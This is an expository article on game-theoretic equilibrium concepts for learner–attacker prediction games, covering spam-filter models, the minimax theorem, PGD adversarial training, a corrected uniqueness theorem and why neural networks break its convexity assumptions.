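# Equilibrium concepts for learner–attacker prediction games with neural networks and non-convex losses

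## The game between a learner and an attacker who changes the data

A prediction game is a mathematical model of machine learning in which a learner builds a predictive model and an attacker changes the data that model will receive. The learner might be an email provider that trains a spam filter, and the attacker might be a spammer who rewrites messages to get past it. Each side's best action depends on what the other does, so researchers look for an equilibrium, a pair of actions that neither side has reason to abandon. They developed much of this theory for linear filters with well-behaved losses. Neural networks violate its assumptions, so researchers have proposed several other notions of equilibrium to replace the original one.

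Ordinary supervised learning assumes that the examples seen in training and in use come from the same probability distribution. Spammers deliberately break this assumption. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), an early formal treatment of the problem, described spammers who padded their emails with innocent words and broke up telltale ones with punctuation. Once filters caught these tricks, new ones appeared. *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) reports a similar trick in phishing messages, which use invisible Unicode characters to disguise words from email filters. TheMailer, a $6,000 phishing kit described in *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (Udinmwen, 2026), automates the attacker's response to filters by testing scam emails against them and rewriting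 the blocked ones until they get through.

Malware authors often do much the same, submitting early versions to public scanning services and editing the code until no scanner flags it (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026, *Trident*). In the same paper, the F1 score of a classifier that uses only static features (a file's headers, strings and bytes, read without running it) fell from 0.975 to 0.91 in a year. F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The decline can be much worse over longer periods. In *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), static-feature detectors trained on Android apps from 2013 had F1 scores of about 0.89 to 0.92 on apps from 2014, but only 0.39 to 0.44 on apps from 2016 and 2017.

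Not all of that decline can be attributed to attackers. In the Android data, the features of harmless apps drifted further from their 2013 state than those of malware did, probably because programming interfaces and development habits changed. Dalvi and colleagues distinguished ordinary drift, in which the data change with time, from a game, in which the data change as a function of the classifier itself. Retraining on fresh data helps with both, but only the second requires a model of an opponent.

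### What the players choose and what they pay

The learner chooses the parameters θ of a model. The attacker chooses changed inputs x̃ᵢ in place of the original inputs xᵢ. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, give each player a cost of the following form, in slightly different notation:

learner's cost = Σᵢ cᵢ ℓ(h_θ(x̃ᵢ), yᵢ) + ρ Ω(θ)

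attacker's cost = Σᵢ dᵢ m(h_θ(x̃ᵢ), yᵢ) + σ Ψ(x, x̃)

Here h_θ(x̃ᵢ) is the model's score for the changed message and yᵢ is the true label, spam or not. The functions ℓ and m measure how bad that score is for the learner and for the attacker, and the weights cᵢ and dᵢ let some messages matter more than others (a provider may lose a customer over one blocked invoice). The last term in each line is a regularizer, which penalizes the player's own action with a strength set by ρ or σ. The learner's penalty discourages overfitting, while the attacker's grows with the distance between the original and changed data.

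The game must penalize the attacker for changing data, because otherwise the learner would have no hope and because real attackers also lose something when they make changes. A spammer who edits an advertisement until nobody can tell what it sells gains nothing by getting it past the filter. In the model of Dalvi and colleagues, the attacker can alter only malicious items. It looks for the edits with the smallest total penalty that make the filter accept the item, and makes them only if that penalty is smaller than the benefit of getting through.

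In a zero-sum game, one player's loss is exactly the other's gain, so a single function f(θ, δ) describes both. The learner chooses θ to minimize f, and the attacker chooses δ, the change to the data, to maximize it. In other games, the players' losses need not be opposites. Brückner and colleagues point out that a phisher wants to profit from stolen accounts, which isn't the opposite of an email provider's goal of catching spam with almost no false alarms. A learner who prepares for the most damaging attack may therefore be preparing for an attack that nobody intends to carry out.

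The order of moves matters too. Brückner (2012), in *Prediction Games*, matches different orders to different kinds of spam filtering. A provider that screens its customers' outgoing mail plays something close to a simultaneous game, since a spammer who guesses wrong is likely to lose the account before adapting. A security company that ships a filter for users' own computers moves first, and spammers can study the product until the next release. The attacker may move first when the filter runs on a mail server, since it receives the new messages, though not their labels, before it has to classify them. In all these cases Brückner treats the long arms race as a series of separate one-round games, because spammers rent networks of hijacked computers for a campaign and want each campaign to pay for itself.

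### Nash and Stackelberg equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions from which neither player gains by changing only their own. For a zero-sum game, a pair (θ\*, δ\*) is a Nash equilibrium if, for every θ and δ the players could choose,

f(θ\*, δ) ≤ f(θ\*, δ\*) ≤ f(θ, δ\*).

The left inequality means that no attack does better against θ\*, and the right one means that no model does better against δ\*. This is the natural equilibrium concept when the learner and attacker move simultaneously.

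When the learner moves first and the attacker sees the model before replying, the natural concept is a Stackelberg equilibrium. The learner computes the damage from the attacker's best reply to each model, φ(θ) = max over δ of f(θ, δ), and commits to the model θ\* with the smallest φ(θ). Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2020), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, call the pair (θ\*, δ\*), where δ\* is the attacker's best reply to θ\*, a global minimax point. A different model might do better against δ\*, but the learner has already committed, and the attacker would have replied differently to that model.

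A small game shows the difference between Nash and Stackelberg equilibria. The learner chooses a number θ between 0 and 1, the attacker chooses a number δ in the same range, and the learner's loss is (θ − δ)². For example, the learner might be guessing where on some scale the next spam message will lie. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) uses this game as its example of a min-max problem in which no pair (θ, δ) is a Nash equilibrium. The learner's best response to any fixed δ is θ = δ, but when the two numbers are equal, the attacker can increase the loss by moving to the farther endpoint. A Stackelberg equilibrium does exist. If the learner goes first, its best choice is θ = ½, the attacker replies with 0 or 1, and the loss is ¼. If the attacker goes first, the learner copies the attacker's number and the loss is 0.

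So far each player has chosen a single action, which game theorists call a pure strategy. In a mixed strategy, the player draws an action at random from a probability distribution. Suppose the attacker tosses a fair coin to choose between 0 and 1. The learner's expected loss is then ½θ² + ½(1 − θ)², which is smallest at θ = ½, where it equals ¼. If the learner guesses ½, the attacker can do no better than choosing 0 or 1. The coin toss and the guess of ½ therefore form a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies, even though the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies.

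Algorithms rarely land exactly on an equilibrium, so it helps to measure how far off a pair of actions is. The Nash gap adds up what each player could gain by deviating alone, as *Projected Variational Quantum Extragradient for Zero-Sum Games* (2026) defines it. In a zero-sum game the sum comes to

gap(θ, δ) = max over δ′ of f(θ, δ′) − min over θ′ of f(θ′, δ).

The gap is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. If the gap is below ε, neither player can gain more than ε. Conversely, if neither player can gain more than ε, the gap is at most 2ε. *A Direct Second-Order Method for Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2025) also uses this 2ε bound. In the guessing game, the learner can copy any δ, so the second term is always zero. The first term is always at least ¼, so no algorithm can find a pair of pure strategies with a gap smaller than ¼.

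### Convexity and the minimax theorem

The classical guarantees depend on the shapes of the cost functions and the action sets. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, and concave if the line never passes above it. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside the set, as it does for a disc but not for a crescent.

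A strongly convex function has at least some fixed positive amount of curvature everywhere. A function that is only convex can have a flat bottom, like a bathtub with a level floor, and reach its minimum at many points. Strong convexity rules this out, so the function has at most one minimum point. Formally, a function of θ is strongly convex if it stays convex after we subtract some positive multiple of the squared length ‖θ‖².

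A set in ordinary finite-dimensional space is compact if it is bounded and includes its boundary. For example, if an attacker may brighten a pixel by any amount up to and including 0.3, a worst attack exists. If the amount must be less than 0.3 and the loss keeps rising towards that limit, the attacker can always do slightly better, so there is no best reply. On compact action sets, a continuous zero-sum game always has a global minimax point, as Jin and colleagues note, whatever the curvature of f, but guaranteeing a Nash equilibrium requires further conditions.

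The minimax theorem supplies it. Let both action sets be compact and convex, and let f be continuous, convex in θ for every fixed δ, and concave in δ for every fixed θ. Then

min over θ of max over δ of f(θ, δ) = max over δ of min over θ of f(θ, δ).

The learner moves first on the left side, and the attacker moves first on the right. In any zero-sum game the left side is at least as large as the right, because moving second can't hurt. The theorem shows that in a convex-concave game the two sides are equal, so moving second doesn't help either. It doesn't apply to the guessing game because (θ − δ)² is convex in δ, not concave. The loss rises toward both ends of the attacker's range and is lower in between.

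Let v be the common value. Let θ\* be the learner's best commitment, which keeps the loss at or below v whatever the attacker does, and let δ\* be the attacker's best commitment, which keeps the loss at or above v whatever the learner does. Then f(θ\*, δ\*) must equal v, and neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, so (θ\*, δ\*) is a Nash equilibrium. In such a game, a provider could publish its filter without doing any worse.

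John von Neumann proved the first version of the theorem in 1928, for players who randomize over finitely many actions. Randomizing makes the expected cost linear in each player's probabilities, and therefore both convex and concave. The theorem doesn't guarantee a unique equilibrium; if f is constant, every pair is an equilibrium. Classical uniqueness results assume strong convexity and some further conditions, and Brückner and colleagues proved such a result for costs that need not be zero-sum.

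### Adversarial training

For neural networks the usual version of the game is adversarial training, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. On a training sample of n examples the learner solves

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ max over δᵢ in S of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ).

L is the loss of a network with parameters θ, typically cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the true label a low probability. S is the set of allowed changes, such as those that move no pixel by more than ε. The attacker solves the inner maximization, whose value for one example is that example's robust loss, φ(θ) = max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y). Since the attacker may pick a separate δᵢ for every example, the average of the maxima equals the maximum of the average, and the whole expression is a zero-sum game in which the learner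 moves first. The set S also replaces the attacker's gradual penalty with a hard limit, so the attacker can make any change in S without penalty but none outside it.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network in reasonable time, so the training loop relies on an approximate attack, projected gradient descent (PGD). For one example (x, y) and the current θ, it works like this:

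1. Pick a random starting change δ inside S.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which tells the attacker for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it raises the loss.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project back into S. When S is a limit per pixel, this just means resetting any pixel that has gone past its limit to the limit.
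5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times.

Each step replaces δ with Π_S(δ + α · sign(∇_δ L(θ, x + δ, y))), where Π_S is the projection. The method is called "descent" because increasing the loss is the same as decreasing its negative. On MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of size 0.01 and limited the change to each pixel to 0.3. A pixel that started at 0.50 could therefore end anywhere from 0.20 to 0.80, and if a step took it to 0.81, the projection returned it to 0.80.

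The outer loop is ordinary training on attacked inputs. The learner draws a batch of examples, runs PGD on each against the current network, and takes a gradient step on θ to lower the loss on the resulting inputs. It repeats this for the next batch, restarting PGD against the updated network. With 40 attack steps, each update takes 40 gradient computations for the attacker and one for the learner. Training against attacks that need less computation can fail badly. When Mądry and colleagues trained with a single large step, the networks learned to resist that step but had no resistance to PGD.

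PGD never overestimates the robust loss, because no change it finds is more damaging than the worst one. It is hard to know how far it falls short. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly. This is decent evidence that gradient-based attacks seldom find anything much worse, though they concede that isolated maxima with higher loss could still exist. The loss of a neural network is generally neither convex in θ nor concave in δ, so the minimax theorem does not guarantee that the order of moves doesn't matter or that a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium exists.

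Any equilibrium concept for this game therefore has to address whether an equilibrium exists, whether it is unique, and whether it can be computed. Existence can easily fail, as the guessing game shows. In a zero-sum game, having several equilibria does little harm, because they all have the same value and the players can follow different ones. Brückner and colleagues warn that with general costs, either player can end up arbitrarily badly off if the two follow different equilibria. Dalvi and colleagues observed that even with finitely many feature values, the number of possible actions grows doubly exponentially with the number of features, and they gave up on computing equilibria in general.

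The equilibrium may not describe what a real attacker will do. Dalvi and colleagues thought it "highly unrealistic" to assume that the opponent plays optimally, and instead had the two sides take turns, each responding to the other's latest move. Brückner and colleagues also doubt the Stackelberg game's assumption that the attacker is fully informed, because email providers don't publish complete descriptions of their defences. An attacker using a kit like TheMailer, which tests drafts and rewrites the ones that fail, seems to fall somewhere between one who acts without seeing the model and one who has read it.

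## When a unique equilibrium is guaranteed: the convex prediction game

The minimax theorem covers only zero-sum games. Brückner and colleagues studied the game in which both players move at once and their costs need not be exact opposites. They gave conditions that guarantee at least one Nash equilibrium, and stricter conditions that guarantee exactly one. Existence requires little beyond convexity. Uniqueness also depends on the strength of the penalties on the two players, and an earlier theorem was wrong because it left this out.

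### A linear filter and an attacker who moves points

A fixed feature map turns each email into a list of numbers, such as indicators of which words it contains. From here on, x stands for that list. The learner uses a linear filter, which scores each email by the weighted sum h_θ(x) = θᵀx and blocks it when the score is positive. The label y is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail.

The attacker moves the feature vectors of the n training emails from x₁, …, xₙ to x̃₁, …, x̃ₙ without changing the labels. The moved points represent future mail by showing how the training emails would look if their senders had already adapted. The players' costs follow the formulas given earlier. In the paper's examples, the learner's penalty is Ω(θ) = ½‖θ‖², and the attacker's penalty Ψ is the average of ½‖x̃ᵢ − xᵢ‖² over the emails.

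This "attacker" combines all senders, including legitimate ones, who also lose something when a filter blocks their mail. It moves points freely in feature space, so there may be no actual email with the features x̃ᵢ, and searching for one is a separate computation. Both players use pure strategies. In 2011, two of the authors published a version in which the learner moves first.

### What existence needs

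The existence result rests on three conditions, which the paper groups together as Assumption 2:

- For each label, both losses ℓ and m are convex and twice continuously differentiable as functions of the score.
- Both regularizers are strongly convex and twice continuously differentiable in the player's own action.
- Both action sets are non-empty, compact and convex, and have finite dimension.

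Under these conditions the game has at least one Nash equilibrium (Lemma 1), largely because the model is linear. The score θᵀx̃ is linear in θ when the data are fixed and linear in x̃ when the filter is fixed, so a convex function of the score is convex in each player's own action. Adding a strongly convex penalty gives each player exactly one best reply to each of the opponent's actions, and that reply changes continuously with the opponent's action.

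Brückner illustrates why an equilibrium exists when each player chooses a number between 0 and 1. The possible pairs of actions form a square. One player's best replies form a continuous curve from the bottom edge to the top, and the other's form a continuous curve from the left edge to the right. The curves must cross, and at a crossing each player's action is the best reply to the other's.

Guaranteeing that an equilibrium exists doesn't require all of Assumption 2. SUTD's *Foundations of Variational Inequalities* presents a theorem of Gérard Debreu that requires only compact convex action sets and continuous payoffs that are concave in each player's own action (equivalently, costs that are convex in it), though the guessing game doesn't meet even these weaker conditions. Under these conditions, a player may have a set of equally good replies, so the proof uses a fixed-point theorem for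 sets instead of the crossing curves.

The paper describes the smoothness and strong convexity requirements as weak restrictions in practice. Logistic regression already satisfies them. The support vector machine's hinge loss has a kink, so the paper replaces it with a smooth "trigonometric" loss. The paper acknowledges that requiring convex action sets may be restrictive when features can only be 0 or 1.

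### A game with three equilibria

Even when the players' best-response curves must cross, they may cross more than once. Brückner plots a game with three Nash equilibria, one of them worse for both players than another, even though each player always has a single best response. The same thing can happen with an ordinary logistic loss and a single email.

Suppose the training sample is one spam email with one feature, whose value is 14. The learner chooses a weight θ between −5 and 5, and the spammer changes the feature to some value x̃ between 0 and 20. Let their costs be

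learner's cost = log(1 + e^(−θx̃)) + 0.05 θ²

spammer's cost = log(1 + e^(θx̃)) + 0.05 (x̃ − 14)².

The learner wants a high score and the spammer wants a low one. Both penalties have strength 0.1, and the game satisfies every part of Assumption 2. Setting the derivative of each player's cost with respect to their own action to zero gives θ = 10x̃/(1 + e^(θx̃)) and x̃ = 14 − 10θ/(1 + e^(−θx̃)). The table lists the three solutions to these equations, followed by two outcomes in which the players aim at different equilibria.

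| Outcome | θ | x̃ | Learner's cost | Spammer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-weight equilibrium | 1.67 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 10.3 |
| Middle equilibrium | 1.23 | 2.37 | 0.13 | 9.7 |
| Light-weight equilibrium | 0.61 | 7.92 | 0.03 | 6.7 |
| Learner plays light, spammer plays heavy | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 9.7 |
| Learner plays heavy, spammer plays light | 1.67 | 7.92 | 0.14 | 15.1 |

The heavy-weight equilibrium sustains itself because a large weight drives the spammer to remove nearly all of the feature, and the learner then needs a large weight to catch the email from the little that is left. Both players would be better off at the light-weight equilibrium, but neither can reach it by changing only its own strategy.

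The last two rows show the risk when each player chooses an equilibrium independently. If the learner plays its strategy from the light-weight equilibrium and the spammer plays its strategy from the heavy-weight one, the learner's loss is 0.50, higher than at any equilibrium. In the opposite case, the spammer's loss is 15.1, also higher than at any equilibrium.

In his doctoral thesis, quoted in Battigalli's *Game Theory* (2026), John Nash based an argument for his equilibrium concept on the principle that a rational prediction of play should be unique. If the players can work out that prediction and still have no reason to depart from it, it must be a Nash equilibrium. Battigalli calls the presumption of uniqueness the weakness of the argument, since some games have several equilibria.

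Brückner and colleagues argue that playing a Nash equilibrium is rational only if four conditions hold: the players move simultaneously, they know both cost functions and both action sets, they minimize their own costs, and the equilibrium is unique. The first three are assumptions about the application. Uniqueness is a property of the cost functions, so it can be proved or disproved mathematically.

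### What uniqueness adds

The uniqueness theorem (Theorem 8) keeps Assumption 2 and adds three more conditions, the paper's Assumption 3:

1. The two losses have the same curvature: ℓ″(z, y) = m″(z, y) for every score z that can occur and both labels.
2. The strengths of the penalties satisfy ρσ > τ² · Σᵢ cᵢdᵢ / (λμ).
3. Either the players give each email the same weight (cᵢ = dᵢ), or the attacker's marginal penalty for moving one email doesn't depend on where it moves the others.

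In the second condition, λ is the smallest curvature of the learner's regularizer Ω anywhere in the learner's action set, and μ is the smallest curvature of the attacker's regularizer Ψ. τ is the largest value of ½|ℓ′(z, y) + m′(z, y)|, half the size of the sum of the two losses' slopes. If the slopes always cancel, τ is zero and any positive penalties satisfy the condition.

The paper calls the equal-curvature condition a crucial restriction. The logistic loss ℓ = log(1 + e^(−yz)) and its mirror image m = log(1 + e^(yz)) satisfy it because they differ only by the linear term yz. The trigonometric loss also qualifies because its curvature is symmetric around zero. A smoothed hinge loss does not, because it bends near yz = 1 while its mirror image bends near yz = −1. The paper's suggestion that mirroring works for any loss that depends only on yz, including the hinge loss, is therefore too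 broad.

### How the proof works

The proof builds on a result by Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*. Take the gradient of each player's cost with respect to that player's own action, multiply it by a fixed positive weight for that player, and stack the results into one long vector g, the pseudo-gradient. Rosen's condition is that for any two different combinations of actions a and b,

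(g(a) − g(b))ᵀ(a − b) > 0.

This condition allows at most one equilibrium. Suppose a and b are two different equilibria. No player can lower its cost by moving slightly from its action in a towards its action in b, so g(a)ᵀ(b − a) ≥ 0. Likewise, g(b)ᵀ(a − b) ≥ 0. Adding the two inequalities gives (g(a) − g(b))ᵀ(a − b) ≤ 0, which contradicts the condition.

Brückner and colleagues apply this to a game with n + 1 players: the learner and n separate attackers, each of whom moves one email. Splitting the attacker this way doesn't change the equilibria, because the attacker's cost is smooth and convex in all the points together, so an attacker who can't gain by moving any single email can't gain by moving several. The split allows a different weight for each email in the pseudo-gradient, and they use cᵢ/dᵢ for email i and 1 for the learner.

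To check Rosen's condition they differentiate g. If the resulting matrix J, the pseudo-Jacobian, is positive definite everywhere, meaning that vᵀJv > 0 for every non-zero vector v, the condition holds. With one email, one feature, equal weights and squared penalties, v is a pair of numbers (a, b), one for each player's direction of movement. When the two losses have equal curvature,

vᵀJv = ℓ″ · (ax̃ + bθ)² + ρa² + (ℓ′ + m′)ab + σb².

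The first term is never negative, because ℓ is convex. The remaining three terms have a positive sum for every non-zero (a, b) exactly when ρσ > (½(ℓ′ + m′))². Requiring this at every possible score gives the condition on the penalties for this small case, ρσ > τ².

With many emails the authors split J into three matrices and use a different part of Assumption 3 for each.

| Matrix | What it contains | Property | What secures it |
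|---|---|---|---|
| Loss curvature | Second derivatives of ℓ and m | Positive semi-definite | Convex losses with equal curvature |
| Loss slopes | First derivatives of ℓ and m, with the minimum curvatures ρλ and σμ on the diagonal | Positive definite | The lower bound on ρσ |
| Remaining penalty curvature | Whatever curvature the regularizers have beyond λ and μ | Positive semi-definite | Equal weights, or separate penalties for separate emails |

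Positive semi-definite means that vᵀJv is never negative but may be zero. For the loss-curvature matrix, this value is zero when, for example, a = −θ and b = x̃ in the formula above, because small moves in that direction leave the score unchanged. The penalties therefore have to make the inequality strict. The third part of Assumption 3 is there because the weights cᵢ/dᵢ rescale the rows of the matrix that belong to different emails. If the attacker's penalty linked those emails, uneven rescaling could stop the matrix from being positive definite.

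These conditions are sufficient, but a game that violates them may still have a unique equilibrium. *Generalising Diagonal Strict Concavity Property for Uniqueness of Nash Equilibrium* (Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan, 2016) extended Rosen's condition and proved uniqueness for some other games.

### The flawed theorem of 2009

*Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) had stated a much more general theorem, without a bound on ρσ. It also assumed smooth convex losses, strictly convex regularizers and compact convex action sets, but its only other condition was that one loss increase with the score while the other decrease. It allowed any positive penalty strengths and didn't require the losses to have equal curvature.

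Their proof split the pseudo-Jacobian into two main parts, showed that one had nonnegative eigenvalues and the other had positive eigenvalues, and concluded that the whole matrix was positive definite. Positive eigenvalues imply positive definiteness for symmetric matrices, but the pseudo-Jacobian is generally not symmetric. Christian Kanzow, a mathematician at the University of Würzburg, found the mistake and became a co-author of the corrected paper.

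A non-symmetric matrix can have only positive eigenvalues without being positive definite. For example, the matrix J with rows (1, 10) and (0, 1) has only the eigenvalue 1, but vᵀJv = −8 for v = (1, −1). Adding two matrices whose eigenvalues are all positive can also produce a negative eigenvalue. The transpose of J has the same eigenvalue as J, but J + Jᵀ has rows (2, 10) and (10, 2) and eigenvalues 12 and −8.

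The 2009 theorem has a flawed proof and a false conclusion. The one-email game above satisfies all of its conditions but has three equilibria. It even uses the loss functions from Brückner and Scheffer's experiments, the logistic loss for the learner and its mirror image for the attacker.

### The condition in numbers

The slopes of these two losses partly cancel. Half their sum has absolute value ½ · |1 − e^(−yz)| / (1 + e^(−yz)), which approaches ½ for very large positive or negative scores but never reaches it. So τ is less than ½ however large the action sets are, and ρσ ≥ ¼ · Σᵢ cᵢdᵢ / (λμ) is sufficient.

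With 400 training emails, as in several of the paper's experiments, and a weight of 1/400 on each email for both players, Σᵢ cᵢdᵢ = 400 · (1/400)² = 0.0025. The learner's penalty ½‖θ‖² has curvature λ = 1. The attacker's penalty is an average over the 400 emails, so μ = 1/400 = 0.0025. Since μ equals Σᵢ cᵢdᵢ, the two cancel and the condition becomes ρσ ≥ 0.25. Against an attacker with σ = 8, a learner with ρ ≥ 1/32 is guaranteed a unique equilibrium. Making the attacker's penalty ten times weaker raises the minimum ρ for this guarantee tenfold.

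Uneven weights can make the condition much stricter. If both players put half of their total weight on the same email and spread the rest evenly over the other 399, Σᵢ cᵢdᵢ rises to about 0.25 and ρσ must be at least 25, a hundred times as much.

In the one-email game, c, d, λ and μ all equal 1, and ρσ = 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.01. This product falls short of the bound of 0.25 by a factor of 25, so the game's three equilibria are consistent with the corrected theorem.

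The 2012 paper uses a slightly different attacker, who dislikes positive scores on both spam and legitimate emails. The learner also wants a low score on legitimate emails, so the slopes of their losses have the same sign there, and half their sum can approach 1. With equal weights, the requirement is then ρσ ≥ 1, which is four times as strict as for opposed losses, even though the players' interests conflict less.

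Experiments tested the bound by running two algorithms from random starting points on samples of 400 emails. One minimizes a weighted version of the Nash gap, and the other takes corrected steps along the pseudo-gradient. Whenever the bound held, both reached the same filter, up to numerical precision. They still agreed when ρσ was a quarter of what the bound requires. With larger violations, some runs failed to converge or moved toward different equilibria. The agreement suggests that the bound is somewhat stricter than necessary, but it doesn't prove uniqueness, since both algorithms may have missed a second equilibrium.

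In practice, σ is hard to determine because it is the attacker's parameter. In the paper's attempt to estimate it from the newest training emails, changing σ had almost no effect on the filter's accuracy on those emails. The paper concludes that σ would be hard to estimate without labelled future mail or other knowledge of the senders. A learner can therefore guarantee uniqueness only for an assumed attacker, although a lower bound on σ would be enough to choose a ρ that guarantees uniqueness.

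With σ fixed at 8, the equilibrium version of logistic regression held up better against attacks. On mail from a commercial provider, ordinary logistic regression had an F1 score of 0.957 on unchanged emails and 0.912 after the attacker made its equilibrium changes. The equilibrium version scored 0.924 and 0.925, so it did worse on unchanged emails but was stable under attack. These attacks were computed from the model itself. On real mail received later, from four collections, the equilibrium version significantly beat ordinary logistic regression in 59 comparisons and lost in 5. Its advantage shrank with larger training sets, and training could take up to 150 times as long.

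### Exactly opposed losses fall outside the theorem

The theorem excludes the most adversarial case, an exactly zero-sum game, when the loss is convex and curved. In a zero-sum game the attacker's loss is m = −ℓ. If ℓ is convex and curved, as the logistic loss is, then −ℓ is concave and violates Assumption 2. It also violates the equal-curvature condition, because −ℓ″ = ℓ″ only where ℓ″ = 0. Only a loss that is linear in the score, such as −yz, satisfies both conditions, and τ is then zero because the learner's and attacker's slopes cancel exactly.

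The mirrored logistic loss describes a different attacker from the one in the zero-sum game, although the change looks small. Suppose a spam email has a score of −3, so the filter already lets it through. Lowering the score slightly further gains the zero-sum attacker about 0.95 per unit of score, but the mirrored attacker only about 0.05. For an email with a score of +3, which the filter blocks, the figures swap. The zero-sum attacker therefore keeps making the learner's worst mistakes worse, while the mirrored attacker works on getting blocked emails through and then largely loses interest, as a spammer plausibly would.

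In 2009, Brückner and Scheffer separately analyzed the case where the players' losses are exactly opposed but each player also has a penalty. They couldn't guarantee a unique equilibrium, but they proved that if there is one, it is the minimax solution of a single joint cost, which is the learner's loss plus the learner's penalty minus the attacker's penalty. This makes the problem a zero-sum game again, and the minimax theorem applies whenever the joint cost is concave in the attacker's action.

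A strong enough penalty on the attacker can guarantee a unique equilibrium. The logistic loss has curvature of at most ¼ in the score, so with equal weights and the squared penalties above, the joint cost is strongly concave in the moved points if σ is greater than ¼‖θ‖² for every θ the learner may choose. If weight vectors have length at most 2, any σ above 1 is enough, and the equilibrium is then unique. The losses in adversarial training are exactly opposed, but a hard limit replaces the attacker's penalty, so nothing offsets the curvature of the loss within that limit. The 2012 theorem therefore does not cover adversarial training, even with a linear model.

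## Which assumptions a neural network breaks

For a linear model, an equilibrium can exist even where the convex theory doesn't apply. In adversarial training with the logistic loss, the attack δ affects the loss only through a linear score, so the attacker pushes that score as far as possible in the harmful direction, and the best attacks on each example form a convex set. If the learner's weights also come from a compact convex set, the fixed-point theorem for set-valued maps guarantees a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium. This argument fails for neural networks, which violate nearly every assumption of the convex theory, though some violations matter much more than others.

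### Convexity in the weights

A neural network's loss can be non-convex in its weights even with one hidden unit and one training example. Suppose the network is f(x) = v · tanh(ux), the example is x = y = 1, both weights range from −2 to 2, and the loss is log(1 + e^(−f)). With weights (u, v) = (2, 2), the network outputs 2 · tanh(2) ≈ 1.93 and the loss is about 0.14. The weights (−2, −2) give the same function, and so the same loss, because the two sign changes cancel. Halfway between these two settings, at (0, 0), the output is 0 and the loss is log 2 ≈ 0.69. If the loss were convex in the weights, it could be no higher than 0.14 there.

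Every other choice of weights in this range gives a smaller output, so (2, 2) and (−2, −2) are the learner's only best replies. Two isolated points do not form a convex set, so the fixed-point argument for the existence of an equilibrium no longer applies. Trained networks behave similarly. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) note in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* that the straight line between two reordered copies of a trained network tends to cross a region of high loss.

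Treating all weights that compute the same function as a single action doesn't restore convexity in general, because the functions themselves don't form a convex set. For example, tanh(x) and tanh(3x) each need one hidden unit, but their average needs two. *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues, 2026) uses and reproves the uniqueness result that implies this. Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018), in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*, showed that for ReLU and sigmoid networks of fixed size, the set stays non-convex even after one adds every function within any fixed distance of it. They point out that fixed-point theorems based on convexity therefore can't be used.

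A game can have an equilibrium even when the assumptions of the existence proof fail. Suppose an attacker in the one-unit game can move x by up to 0.3 and wants to maximize the learner's loss. If the learner plays (2, 2) or (−2, −2), the attacker's best move is to lower x to 0.7. Both weight pairs are still best replies to x = 0.7, so each forms a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium with this attack, at a loss of about 0.16. The game has these two equilibria even though the loss is not convex in the weights and, at these weights, is convex rather than concave in δ.

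### Many copies of the same equilibrium

Those two equilibria differ only in how the weights represent the function. Larger networks have many more such copies, because swapping two hidden units along with all their connections leaves the output unchanged. With n₁, n₂, … units in its hidden layers, a network has at least n₁! · n₂! · … equivalent orderings, as *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) notes. For tanh networks with one hidden layer of n units, none redundant, sign flips and reorderings are the only changes that preserve the function, giving 2ⁿ · n! copies, or about 3.7 billion for ten hidden units.

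This rules out a useful uniqueness theorem for the weights. Suppose the learner's action set and penalty treat all copies alike, as weight decay (a penalty on the squared length of the weight vector) does. If a one-layer tanh network had a unique equilibrium, flipping the signs of any unit's weights would have to leave those weights unchanged. They would then all be zero, and the network would output a constant. Any equilibrium with a non-constant network therefore has copies that are also equilibria, and at most the function it computes can be unique.

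In a network with ReLU units, which output max(0, z), a continuous family of weight settings gives the same output. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) describes this symmetry. Weight decay breaks it because rescaling changes the size of the weights, but weight decay doesn't distinguish between networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units.

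Copies cause little trouble when the game is played, even if it isn't zero-sum, because the attacker faces the same function whichever copy the learner picks. It therefore doesn't matter if the two players have different copies in mind.

### Curvature in the input

The way a network's score varies with its input can eliminate pure-strategy equilibria altogether. Consider a spam filter with two hidden units and the score

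f(x) = tanh(x − θ + 1) − tanh(x − θ − 1) − 1.

The score peaks at x = θ and falls on both sides, so the filter blocks messages whose feature x lies within about 0.96 of θ. Suppose the learner chooses θ between 0 and 4, with the other weights fixed, and a spammer chooses x from the same range. The learner wants θ to equal x, and the spammer wants the endpoint farther from θ, so no pure-strategy equilibrium exists, as in the guessing game.

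The problem in this game is that the spammer's best replies to θ = 2 are 0 and 4, with nothing in between. A linear filter can't create this gap, because its score never rises and then falls along a straight line. The learner's side causes no problem, because it has one best reply to each x and that reply changes continuously.

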